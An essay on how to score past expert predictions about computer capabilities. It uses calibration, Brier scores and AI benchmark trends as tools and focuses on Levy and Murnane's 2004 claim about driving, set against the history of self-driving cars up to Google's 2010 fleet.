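# How expert predictions about what computers can do have turned out, including the 2004 claim about driving

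## What does it take to score a prediction about machines?

Since the 1950s, computer scientists, economists and philosophers have predicted what machines would soon be able to do, and what they would not be able to do for a long time. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, in a book on computers and jobs, gave driving in traffic as an example of work that computers could not easily take over. Carnegie Mellon University (2010) reported that by October 2010 Google's eight self-driving cars had covered more than 1,000 miles of public road with no human intervention and more than 140,000 with slight human help. Whether this proved Levy and Murnane wrong, as it appears to, depends on what exactly they were claiming, how long they meant it to hold, and what they would have accepted as a computer taking over the work. Most old predictions about computers are hard to score for the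 same reasons.

### Five kinds of claim

The boldest prediction is that machines cannot do something at all. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count such statements as predictions because they limit what anyone should expect to see, much as the conservation of energy implies that no perpetual motion machine will ever work. One working counterexample refutes the claim, but nothing can fully confirm it, so the best score it can get is "not refuted yet". Their example is a Boeing engineer who looked at a plane with room for ten people and said that nobody would ever build a bigger one. Most experts say "not easily" or "not for a long time" instead, which makes the prediction a claim about timing with no date attached.

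A dated milestone predicts that machines will do X by year Y. It is a hit if X happens by then and a miss otherwise. This rule is easy to apply but rather crude. A milestone reached a year late gets the same score as one never reached, and one reached fifteen years early counts as a hit even though the forecaster badly misjudged the pace. A fair record should therefore also include the size and direction of the error.

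Some forecasters give a probability, such as a 70% chance of X by year Y. A single forecast of this kind can't be marked right or wrong, because the forecaster allowed for either outcome. Judging how good such forecasts are requires a batch of them and a scoring rule.

Other predictions give a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems for AI systems. These can be marked right or wrong only if the forecaster states a range in advance. If the forecaster gives a single number, one can only report how far it was from the result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks back at forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The best score was 72% when the forecasts were made, and some forecasters expected it to reach about 90%, but the result was nearer 80%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a case where forecasters guessed too low,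 and the actual score of 50.3% was at the far high end of what they had thought possible. Scoring also requires checking whether a perfect score is possible. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified are faulty, so 100% might have been out of reach however capable the AI systems were.

The last kind of claim is that a trend will continue. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. This length is called the system's time horizon, and it is based on how long a skilled person needs for the same tasks. In data that METR published in March 2025, the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Someone who extends that trend from a time horizon of one hour predicts two hours after seven months and four hours after fourteen. The prediction is correct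 if later measurements stay near the trend line, within a margin that somebody has to choose.

The measurements may not be precise enough to compare with a trend line. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of the interval is about thirteen times the bottom. At one doubling every seven months, thirteenfold growth takes roughly 26 months, so this measurement alone could not show whether the trend was on schedule, a year early or some months late. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) adds that the trend shifts somewhat with the choice of tasks, and that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

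Trend forecasts still have some value, and some errors are large enough to detect despite the noise. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster who had made predictions for 2026 in mid-January judged a month later that the ones about software engineering were much too conservative. But whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on the measure used to score it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of task that AI can finish in real research work. If Naam is right, the same forecast could be correct when scored on METR's test but wrong about real research work.

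### Capability, deployment and jobs

Even a claim with an exact date can be about capability, deployment, or what happens to the people who used to do the task. Capability is what a machine can do at least under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Deployment is regular use of the machine for the task, outside tests and demonstrations. Paying out cash at a bank is a very simple task, yet it shows how much the three can differ.

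The capability dates from 27 June 1967, when Barclays installed a machine in a London suburb that exchanged paper vouchers for cash. The British press called it the "robot cashier", according to Marketplace's *Happy birthday ATMs* (2017). Widespread use took much longer. The first American cash machine appeared in 1969, but Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* says the machines became common several decades later, partly because of a law that protected customers whose cards were stolen or misused. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, dates their rapid spread to the mid-1990s, nearly thirty years after the Barclays machine. By 2015 the United States had over 400,000 cash machines.

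Bessen found that the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, as one would expect once machines hand out the cash. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Together, the two changes left the total number of tellers at about 93% of its earlier level (0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93). Tellers also spent less time on cash and more on selling services. University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* reports that American teller jobs rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, while Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, calls them broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. Both can be true if most of the growth came in the 1970s.

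A 1967 prediction that machines would dispense cash within ten years would have been right about capability, since machines were already doing it, but far too early as a forecast of everyday American banking. Schickling says many people in the 1980s predicted that cash machines would soon make tellers obsolete. They were right about what the machines could do and right that banks would install them everywhere, but wrong about tellers' jobs.

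The 1980s forecast that cash machines would reduce teller employment was wrong for thirty years. Teller employment did fall after 2010, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects a further 13% drop by 2035. Schickling attributes the decline to mobile banking, which removed the need to visit a branch. The Bureau likewise puts online banking and branch closures first, with better cash machines as a further cause. The forecast had the outcome roughly right, but it would be generous to count it as a success because the date and the main cause were wrong.

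### Hand-written rules and machine learning

Many wrong predictions about what computers can do come from a mistaken picture of how people build programs. To pay out cash, a machine checks the voucher or card, compares the amount with the balance and counts the notes, and a programmer can write a rule for each step. In the 1980s, companies used this method to build "expert systems", programs that apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts, cites an estimate that one such system was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation $40 million a year by 1986. The method fails for reading the amount on a handwritten cheque, because nobody can write rules that cover every way people draw a 7. Machine learning doesn't need such rules. The programmer collects thousands of images of digits, each labelled with the right answer, and starts with a program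 full of adjustable numbers. A procedure then changes those numbers a little at a time to reduce the errors, until the program also reads digits that were not in the collection. So a forecaster who finds that nobody could write down the rules for a task has learned something about one method of programming, but much less about what machines can do. The opposite mistake is to suppose that learning from examples makes everything quick. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) observed that self-driving cars and housekeeping robots had turned out much harder to build than many people expected, even during what looked like rapid progress.

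### Calibration and the Brier score

One way to check forecasters who give probabilities is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. About 70% of the things a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), by the meteorologist Glenn Brier, includes an early check of this sort on 85 rain forecasts. When the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecasts still carried information, since rain was more common when the stated chance was higher, but anyone using them would have had to lower the high probabilities.

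The other check is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes. With $p_i$ for the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events chances of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and only the 0.9 event happens. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and the score is (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04)/3 = 0.18. Saying 50% every time always scores 0.25, so this forecaster did better than a shrug. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the 0.7. (Brier's original version adds up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the figure used here.)

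The squaring is there for a reason. If an event's true chance is $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when $p = q$. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who correctly believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming certainty. Brier made the same point about weather forecasters who thought they could get better scores by writing down only zeros and ones.

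The second term, $q(1-q)$, reflects how hard the question is, and no skill can reduce it. For an event that really is a coin flip, it equals 0.25. Staff at the forecasting site Metaculus therefore warn against reading a score near 0.25 as proof of ignorance, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster will get one if the questions are close to even. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* notes that people who forecast sports or weather may score better than people who forecast new social movements merely because their questions are easier. Scores on different sets of questions therefore can't be ranked against each other, and a score is most informative when compared with what a simple method would have scored on the same set. The simplest such method is to always say 50%. In Brier's worked example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10, and a forecaster who said 30% every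 time would have scored 0.21 without being able to tell rainy occasions from dry ones.

Metaculus uses an extension of the Brier score for forecasts of a quantity, such as a benchmark score or a year. A forecaster who spreads probability over a range of benchmark scores implicitly gives a chance that the result will fall below 40%, below 41% and so on. The extended score averages the Brier scores of all those yes-or-no forecasts.

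### Which predictions people remember

Hardly any of the well-known predictions about AI came with probabilities, and the well-known ones are an unrepresentative sample. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists reasons why early dates get into print more often than late ones. Someone who expects human-level AI within ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. Optimists about a field are also more likely to join it and become its experts. People who collect predictions add further bias. When the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029, one collection recorded Kurzweil's prediction that it would and left out Kapor's that it would not. Surveys are less biased in this way because people who expect later dates answer them too. AI Impacts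 compared surveys with public statements and very roughly estimated the total bias at less than a decade.

Simple mistakes also distort results. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala concluded from a collection of predictions that AI experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

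Predictions are selected again when people retell them. Open Philanthropy observes that writers who think long-range forecasting works list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while writers who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly. Some popular examples are also unreliable or incomplete quotations. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied the quotation as soon as it appeared, and that the article had other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky had, however, written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon said in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work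 a man can do. His claim was about capability, but it sounds like a prediction about jobs when quoted without the next passage, where he says which jobs people would keep for economic reasons.

A survey from the same period gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. Only 27% said within 20 years, and 42% said more than 50 years.

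### Vague words and missing dates

Many genuine predictions are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which gives dates but no standard of accuracy for "reliable". Another forecast from that year was that a central data store would have "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. This came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, anyone with the figures can score a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000.

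Even a precise forecast can be hard to score, because the figures needed to check it may not exist. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the source found in a later check counted only people aged 15 and over. A missing confidence level is a bigger problem. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a fine record if they were 50% sure of each and a terrible one if they were 90% sure. Most old forecasts don't include how sure the forecaster was.

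When a claim has no obvious test, Armstrong and colleagues recommend extracting the most reasonable version that events could prove false. The philosopher John Lucas, for example, argued that AI is impossible because of Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems. His argument can't be checked because it doesn't rule out anything a machine might be seen to do. Armstrong and colleagues draw from it a weaker but testable prediction that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. They warn that it is tempting to exaggerate an opponent's claim until it is absurd and to weaken a friend's until it is safe from refutation. The best protection is to fix the wording, the date and the test from the original text before looking up what happened.

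## What did Levy and Murnane say about driving in 2004?

Levy, who taught at MIT, and Murnane, who taught at Harvard, wrote about driving as part of a larger question about schools. They wanted to know which skills would still earn a decent living once computers had spread through the workplace, so that schools could teach them. *The New Division of Labor* (Levy and Murnane, 2004) begins with a failed prediction from 1964, when a committee whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal warned President Lyndon Johnson that computers would soon create mass unemployment. Levy and Murnane thought the committee went wrong by expecting computers to soon copy every way in which people process information. Computers had managed only some of them, and in the second chapter, "Why People Still Matter", Levy and Murnane tried to identify which.

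### The left turn

Levy and Murnane arranged tasks along a spectrum, from those that need only well-understood rules to those whose rules nobody can state. *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (Levy and Murnane, 2005), a paper they adapted from the book, shows the spectrum as a chart. Arithmetic and issuing a boarding pass are at the easy end. Predicting whether a borrower will default on a mortgage and recognising a spoken name are in the middle. Writing a legal brief and turning a truck left across oncoming traffic are at the hard end. A lawyer needs far more schooling than a truck driver, but the economists thought both jobs were hard to program because nobody could state the rules.

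The best-known passage describes what the driver faces. *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, a newspaper columnist's blog post, quotes it at some length. The driver "confronts a wall of images and sounds" from oncoming cars, traffic lights, storefronts, billboards, trees and a traffic policeman, and has to judge the size and position of each and how likely it is to be a hazard. Putting this knowledge into software, for all but highly structured situations, was "at present enormously difficult". Computers therefore "cannot easily substitute for humans" in such work. (The quotation usually ends with "jobs like driving" in square brackets, so those three words are a later writer's summary.)

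That claim is heavily hedged. "At present" ties the difficulty to 2004, and "easily" leaves open that someone might manage it with a lot of effort. The exception for highly structured situations covers places where somebody has arranged the surroundings to suit the machine, as on an assembly line. How much arranging a road would need is open to argument.

### From rules to trucks

Levy and Murnane argued that all work involves processing information, as when a chef tastes a sauce or a carpenter feels the hammer hit a nail. Computers process information by executing rules, so a computer can replace a person at a task if somebody can put the information into a form the computer can use and express the processing as rules.

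Levy and Murnane allowed for two kinds of rule. A programmer writes deductive rules from the logic of the task, for example by checking whether the number on a credit card matches a reservation. Inductive rules are equations whose numbers a statistician estimates from past cases, and they counted neural networks among these. Their main example came from Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company. Its statisticians took a large sample of approved mortgages and estimated how well each of fourteen items on the application predicted a default in the first four years. The resulting equation calculates the probability that a new applicant will default. Mortgage underwriters had made a good living twenty years earlier, but by 2004, Levy and Murnane wrote, computers did almost all of the underwriting.

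Levy and Murnane thought computers could also follow rules that a person can't recite, though people sometimes say otherwise. They claimed that neither kind of rule was available for driving. A driver gets information from the street, the sidewalk, the brake pedal and the steering wheel, and this information is hard to represent in a form that a computer can analyse. Even if someone solved that problem, they wrote in the 2005 paper, it was "unlikely we could determine the rules" by which the driver processes the information. They compared this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, where no explanation will save the child from falling a few times.

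The bicycle comparison is good evidence that people cannot state the rules they follow, which rules out the deductive approach but not the inductive one. An underwriter probably could not have dictated Fannie Mae's equation either, and the statisticians did not need an underwriter to do so. To rule out the inductive approach, Levy and Murnane needed a reason why nobody could estimate the rules from examples of driving. The reasons they had were the real difficulty of representing a street scene and the fact that nobody had yet done it. Their definition of the hard end of the spectrum was likewise limited to the present. They called it "pure pattern recognition" and reserved it for tasks that "at least today" nobody could express in either kind of rule.

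### The 2003 paper and Polanyi

Levy and Murnane had developed the idea with David Autor, another MIT economist. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task "routine" if machines can do it by following explicit programmed rules. A task is nonroutine if people do not understand its rules well enough to write them in computer code. Driving a car through city traffic was one of their first examples of a nonroutine task, along with reading scrawled handwriting on a personal cheque. They wrote that both need visual and motor abilities that programmers "cannot at present" describe in rules, so they were already limiting the claim to the present a year before the book.

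Levy and Murnane explained this using the work of the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People now call this tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that someone uses but cannot fully put into words. Polanyi used driving as one example, observing that a thorough course in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill. His remark was about what a person can learn from theory, and the two economists extended it to what a machine can do.

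The 2003 paper also divides tasks into manual ones and cognitive ones, which involve processing information, so there are four groups. Moving a windshield into place on an assembly line is routine and manual, while much of what bookkeepers and telephone operators did is routine and cognitive. Solving new problems and persuading people are nonroutine and cognitive. Driving is nonroutine and manual. Levy and Murnane put driving a truck in the same group in their book. The passage appears in *Frank Levy and Richard Murnane*, an online collection of excerpts from books that cite the pair.

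The group matters because the paper's main prediction did not concern it. Autor and colleagues expected computers to replace people in routine tasks and to make people more productive in nonroutine cognitive ones. For nonroutine manual tasks such as driving, they expected computers to do little of either, and they left these tasks out of their formal model. In that model the economy's output is

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta}\,L_N^{\beta}$$

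where $L_R$ is routine labour, $C$ is computer capital, $L_N$ is nonroutine labour and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Because $C$ is simply added to $L_R$, a computer is a perfect replacement for a routine worker. One more unit of nonroutine labour adds

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial L_N} = \beta\left(\frac{L_R + C}{L_N}\right)^{1-\beta}$$

which rises as $C$ rises. Cheaper computers therefore hold down the pay for routine work and make nonroutine work more valuable.

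Only the price of computing changes over time in this model. Nothing moves a task from $L_N$ to $L_R$, so the model cannot be used to predict when computers will drive, or even to conclude that they never will. The authors took the dividing line from other fields. They cited the psychologist Steven Pinker on vision and movement, quoted the computer scientist Patrick Winston on how little common sense programs had, and thanked two other MIT computer scientists for advice on artificial intelligence. This seems careful enough as a report of informed opinion around 2003.

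They combined descriptions of the work done in each occupation with American employment records from 1960 to 1998, and found that routine work had declined since the 1970s while nonroutine cognitive work had grown. This change was concentrated in industries that were computerising quickly. They calculated that the change in tasks could explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. This is decent evidence about the effects of the computers that existed in those years, but it provides almost none about whether later computers would be able to drive.

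Two footnotes in the paper look more important now than they probably did then. In one, the authors mention that neural networks and similar pattern-recognising software were under development but had played little part in the computer revolution so far. In the other, they warn against assuming that a machine must reproduce everything a person does to take over the person's task, though they do not apply this reasoning to driving. Their example is the cash machine, which took over much of tellers' work although it could not verify a signature or make polite conversation.

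### The firmer version

Levy and Murnane sounded more certain when they talked about the book. In an interview published on 1 June 2004 (Bautz, 2004, *The New Division of Labor*), they said, without adding "at present", that the growing jobs shared two general skills that "computers cannot replicate". One was expert thinking, which they defined as solving new problems that rules cannot solve. The other was complex communication, or conveying a particular interpretation of information, as teachers, negotiators and salespeople do. The interview also contains most of the examples that a later reader can check.

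| Work | What they expected | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing boarding passes | Kiosks increasingly do it | A short series of yes-or-no questions covers the task |
| Call centres | Software handles simple scripts, workers abroad handle harder ones | Everything the operator needs to know fits in a script |
| Basic software coding | It slowly moves offshore | Students everywhere learn the same procedures from the same textbooks |
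| Janitors | The work stays human | Making sense of an unfamiliar room is very hard to program |
| Mechanics, plumbers, carpenters | The work "can't be automated" | They constantly meet new problems |
| Selling to someone who needs convincing | The work stays human | The seller adjusts to the customer's face, questions and tone of voice |

Bautz had asked Levy and Murnane for examples of jobs then moving overseas that computers would eventually have replaced anyway, and their answer included coding. The complaint in 2004 was about coding jobs going to India, but they thought the two threats went together, because work that fits into rules is easy to program and also easy to explain to somebody on another continent.

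Press coverage was at least as firm. In Harvard Gazette's *The computer ate my job* (2004), about a lecture the two gave that May, the reporter paraphrases Murnane as saying that computers "fail at pattern recognition", as well as at expert thinking and complex communication. That is stronger than what the pair wrote. In the June interview they said that computers excel at recognising simple patterns, and the mortgage equation is an example of this. MIT News' *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write*, from January 2005, flatly describes nonroutine work as the kind that computers cannot do, again in the reporter's words. Driving does not come up in any of the three articles.

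### What was the prediction, and for how long?

Levy and Murnane's famous sentences about the left turn, read literally, describe how hard a programming problem was in 2004 and make no prediction. The description was reasonable. That same year, a desert race for robot vehicles went so badly that *Popular Science* called it a debacle.

The book's purpose implies a forecast. Redesigning a school curriculum around what computers can't do makes sense only if those limits will last, so Levy and Murnane must have expected the line between human and computer work to hold for a while, at least roughly. They wrote that the pattern they described was "likely to persist for some time". The closest they came to a date was the title of their last chapter, "The Next Ten Years", which appears in the publisher's contents list for *Why People Still Matter*. That title belongs to their account of the job market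 as a whole, though, and neither the passage about the left turn nor their opening chapter gives a year before which computers would not drive. They also gave no probability, so the forecast can't be graded with a Brier score.

Levy and Murnane also wrote in the opening chapter that the boundary between human and computer work shifts as computer scientists expand what computers can do, and that it would keep shifting in favour of expert thinking and complex communication. Truck driving is neither of those, so the book's advice to schools would have needed hardly any revision even if computers had learned to drive the year after it came out.

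I don't think critics have made too much of the driving example, because the same reasoning supported the claims Levy and Murnane cared about most. They thought mechanics were safe from automation because nobody could write rules for new problems, and truck drivers were hard to replace because nobody could write rules for a left turn against oncoming traffic. A working robot driver would not have shown that computers could repair cars, but it would have removed the main reason for thinking they couldn't.

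The fairest testable version of the claim is probably that, for about ten years from 2004, computers would not readily take over the work of people who drive in ordinary traffic. The verb "substitute" makes it a claim about jobs, but the surrounding argument is about whether anyone can program the behaviour at all. A car that turned left safely across traffic in 2010, with an engineer at the wheel to take over if necessary, would be strong evidence against the argument but hardly any against the claim about jobs.

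### How later writers retold it

Later accounts soon dropped Levy and Murnane's hedges. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, two MIT researchers, did most to make the example famous. In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), they compared the 2004 book with Google's 2010 announcement and said Levy and Murnane had asserted that driving in traffic "is not automatable". Three years later, in *The Second Machine Age*, they said their colleagues had concluded that driving would remain a human task "for the foreseeable future". The second version is fairer, since it at least presents the claim as one about time, but the phrase is Brynjolfsson and McAfee's. They also named pattern recognition and complex communication as the two areas where Levy and Murnane expected people to stay ahead. In the June 2004 interview, the two areas were expert thinking and complex communication. The change makes driving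 a central example in the argument rather than a marginal one.

*Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, a columnist's post, quoted the passage with "at present" and "cannot easily substitute" intact. But its next sentence counted Levy and Murnane among those who doubted that computers could drive, and the post later said that Google's car refutes this conjecture. Other writers were more careful. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey wrote in *The Technology Trap* only that people still had the advantage in pattern recognition when Levy and Murnane's book came out. Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, criticised the 2003 paper harshly but described it as claiming that driving could not be "readily" automated, which is about right.

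Levy and Murnane are partly to blame for the stronger retelling. They wrote that computers "cannot replicate" certain skills and that a mechanic's work "can't be automated", so readers could easily assume they meant the same about truck driving.

### What the authors said afterwards

By 2013 Google's cars were well known, and Levy and Murnane (2013) discussed them in *Dancing with Robots*, a report for the think tank Third Way. They kept the two conditions from the earlier work but used a new example, in which a softball rolls into the street ahead of a car. A laser measures it as a ball three and a half inches across, which is not very dangerous. An experienced driver brakes anyway, because a child may be running after it.

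Levy and Murnane's 2013 objection differs from the one that made the left turn famous. In 2004, the driver's problem was making sense of a mass of images and sounds. In the 2013 example, the machine detects the ball and measures it accurately but lacks common sense. A programmer could easily add a rule about braking for balls, but Levy and Murnane reasonably objected that people rely on thousands of such facts, each too obvious to notice.

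Levy and Murnane argued that Google's engineers had made the car's job simpler. The car carried detailed digital maps, edited by hand, of the limited number of roads on which Google was testing it, and a human driver dealt with emergencies. This defence fits the exception for highly structured situations in the 2004 passage, so they did not invent it after the fact. But it is only a partial defence, because a map shows where the lanes and traffic lights are but does not control the other drivers, who make a left turn hard.

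Levy later made a similar point about degrees of automation. Susskind had written that a type of driverless car appeared two years after the 2003 paper, and credits Levy with pointing out that these early cars ranked low on the scale engineers use to grade how much of the driving a car does itself. Levy's view of tacit knowledge seems to have changed more. In a 2016 paper about predicting court rulings, which Susskind quotes, Levy and Dana Remus say that a machine-learning model can make a judge's tacit procedure explicit as a mathematical formula.

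The 2013 report kept to the original position on trucks, though. Levy and Murnane listed "safely driving a truck" among the nonroutine manual tasks, along with cleaning a building and setting gems in engagement rings. They added that computerisation should have little effect on the percentage of the workforce doing such tasks. This prediction is easier to check than anything they had written about the left turn, because employment statistics can measure that percentage, but they again gave no date.

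## Did the driverless cars of 2010 prove them wrong?

When Levy and Murnane's book came out in 2004, cars had been steering themselves on public motorways for more than ten years, always with somebody aboard to take over. This matters because the two economists' mistake would be worse if their claim was already false then than if later research made it false.

### Motorways before 2004

The leading group in Europe was Ernst Dickmanns's, at the German armed forces' university in Munich. In 1987 its van drove itself at speed along an Autobahn without traffic, according to Dyna-Vision, a website about the group's work. The software searched camera pictures for edges, estimated what object might have produced them, predicted where those edges should be in the next picture, and used the error to correct the estimate.

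The van had a military licence plate, so in 1992 the army could let it drive itself in ordinary traffic without asking any civilian authority. Dickmanns (2015), in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, recalls that the responsible officer watched the project for six years before agreeing. In autumn 1994 the group and Daimler-Benz showed two Mercedes saloons on a three-lane motorway near Paris. The cars drove at up to 130 km/h (81 mph), tracked up to five other vehicles and changed lanes. The safety driver, a person in a self-driving test car who can take over, had to approve each lane change by switching on the indicator. Once, one of the cars was pulling out to overtake a bus when the bus pulled out too. The software eased off the throttle, and the car followed the bus into the middle lane. The software then prompted the safety driver to approve a second lane change, and the car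 passed the bus. Dickmanns adds that all this worked only in favourable light and surroundings.

In 1995 one of the cars drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark. It drove itself for more than 1,600 km, about 95% of the distance attempted, and went about 160 km at most without help. It failed at roadworks because in Germany temporary yellow lines overrule the white ones, and the two look the same to a black-and-white camera. The car reached almost 180 km/h on an empty stretch, but Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* notes that at that speed the safety driver had to spot distant obstacles.

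Carnegie Mellon University was the main American centre for this research. Dean Pomerleau's program ALVINN, from 1989, was a neural network that took in a picture of the road and put out a steering direction. It learned to do this from examples, with no written rules about what a road looks like. In *Back to the Future* (Crowe, 2015), Pomerleau's colleague Todd Jochem recalls that by late 1994 ALVINN had gone about as far as it could. Pomerleau scrapped it and within months wrote a replacement, RALPH. It converted the camera picture into a view from above, then looked for the curve along which lane markings, pavement joints and other features lined up most sharply. Anyone studying the field in 2004 would have seen a hand-written method beat a learned one.

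In July 1995 RALPH steered a minivan for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, or 98.2%. This is higher than the German 95%, but the minivan did much less of the driving. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!* states that the two researchers worked the throttle and brake. Franke (2013), in *Making Bertha See*, says the minivan had radar cruise control. The researchers' version is more likely, since Jochem's equipment list includes a computer, a camera, a GPS receiver and a gyroscope but no radar.

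Two years later, at the request of Congress, a consortium demonstrated automated driving on a San Diego motorway. *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) describes eight Buicks that ran 6.5 metres apart, following magnets that engineers had sunk into the road every 1.4 metres. Carnegie Mellon's cars and buses used cameras and radar instead of magnets. They followed a script when they changed lanes and swerved around a plastic barrel, and the organisers arranged the traffic to make lane changes easy. One car stopped when obstacles blocked its lane, instead of going around them, because a simulation indicated traffic in the next lane. A safety driver could overpower the steering motor at any time.

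None of these drives tested a left turn across oncoming traffic. On a motorway everybody in view is going the same way, most lanes have markings, and there are no traffic lights or pedestrians. Levy and Murnane had made an exception for highly structured situations, which arguably include motorways, so the evidence available in 2004 didn't contradict them. But it might have made them more cautious about the future. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), Pomerleau recalled that in 1995 the team was saying fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away, which would mean between 2005 and 2015. He was looking back twenty years later, but his account suggests that some of the people building the cars didn't think the remaining problems were hopeless.

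### From the desert to a mock city

Other roboticists were less hopeful. In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a race across more than 100 miles of desert for vehicles with nobody aboard. Chris Urmson, who worked on Carnegie Mellon's entries, told Carnegie Mellon University that the consensus in the field was that the race was "too hard". DARPA later held three contests.

| Year | Course | Length | Finishers | Best vehicle |
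|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Mojave Desert, Barstow to Primm | 142 miles | None of 13 starters | Sandstorm (Carnegie Mellon), 7.4 miles |
| 2005 | Mojave Desert, near Primm | 131.6 miles | 5 | Stanley (Stanford), 6 hours 54 minutes |
| 2007 | Mock city with traffic | Over 50 miles | 6 | Boss (Carnegie Mellon) |

The vehicles in the March 2004 race did even worse than their distances suggest. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists what stopped each one. Four of the thirteen failed at the start. One locked its brakes, one circled the wrong way and two hit walls. Another flipped over at its first right-angle bend. One kept detecting bushes beside the road and backing away from them, and stopped for good after 1.2 miles. Sandstorm went furthest before it got stuck on a bank of earth on a mountain road.

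Vision Systems Design's *Stanford's Stanley wins DARPA Grand Challenge* reports that nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a course nearly as long, and Stanley won $2 million with an average speed of 19.1 mph. Sandstorm came second, at 18.6 mph according to Watzman. A forecaster who used the 2004 result to judge how far away success was would have made a large error. But the desert races mostly tested whether vehicles could stay on a rough track and avoid fixed obstacles. They had little to do with the left turn, which is difficult because of other drivers.

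The 2007 contest, the Urban Challenge, came only three years after the book and was much closer to ordinary driving. Vehicles had to obey traffic laws on city-style streets that they shared with other robots and with cars driven by people. Boss won the $2 million prize, and six vehicles finished, according to DARPA (2014). However, the course was closed and the human drivers knew they were in a robot contest, so it was a good deal easier than driving in a real town.

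### What Google and VisLab did in 2010

Google recruited Urmson, Stanford team leader Sebastian Thrun and several of their former colleagues. Google (2010) announced in October that its driverless cars had covered over 140,000 miles, including Hollywood Boulevard and the steep hairpins of Lombard Street in San Francisco. "Trained operators" were in the cars throughout. CBS News' *Robot Cars Invade Calif., on Orders From Google*, drawing on the *New York Times*, described a driver at the wheel who occasionally stepped in and a technician who watched the navigation system.

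It is hard to tell from a mileage total how much the human help mattered. During a ride with a reporter, the driver took the wheel when a cyclist ran a red light. According to the blog post *Google robocar breakthrough* (2010), sensor records later showed that the car had detected the bicycle and would probably have avoided it. A takeover therefore doesn't prove that the software was about to fail. The driver was also there to prevent accidents, so the low accident count doesn't prove that the software was safe. A reader of the blog objected that the only question that mattered was how many times the cars would have crashed on their own, and the blog's writer agreed that this was the big question. Engineers could partly answer it by replaying each takeover in simulation, but Google's announcement gave only the miles.

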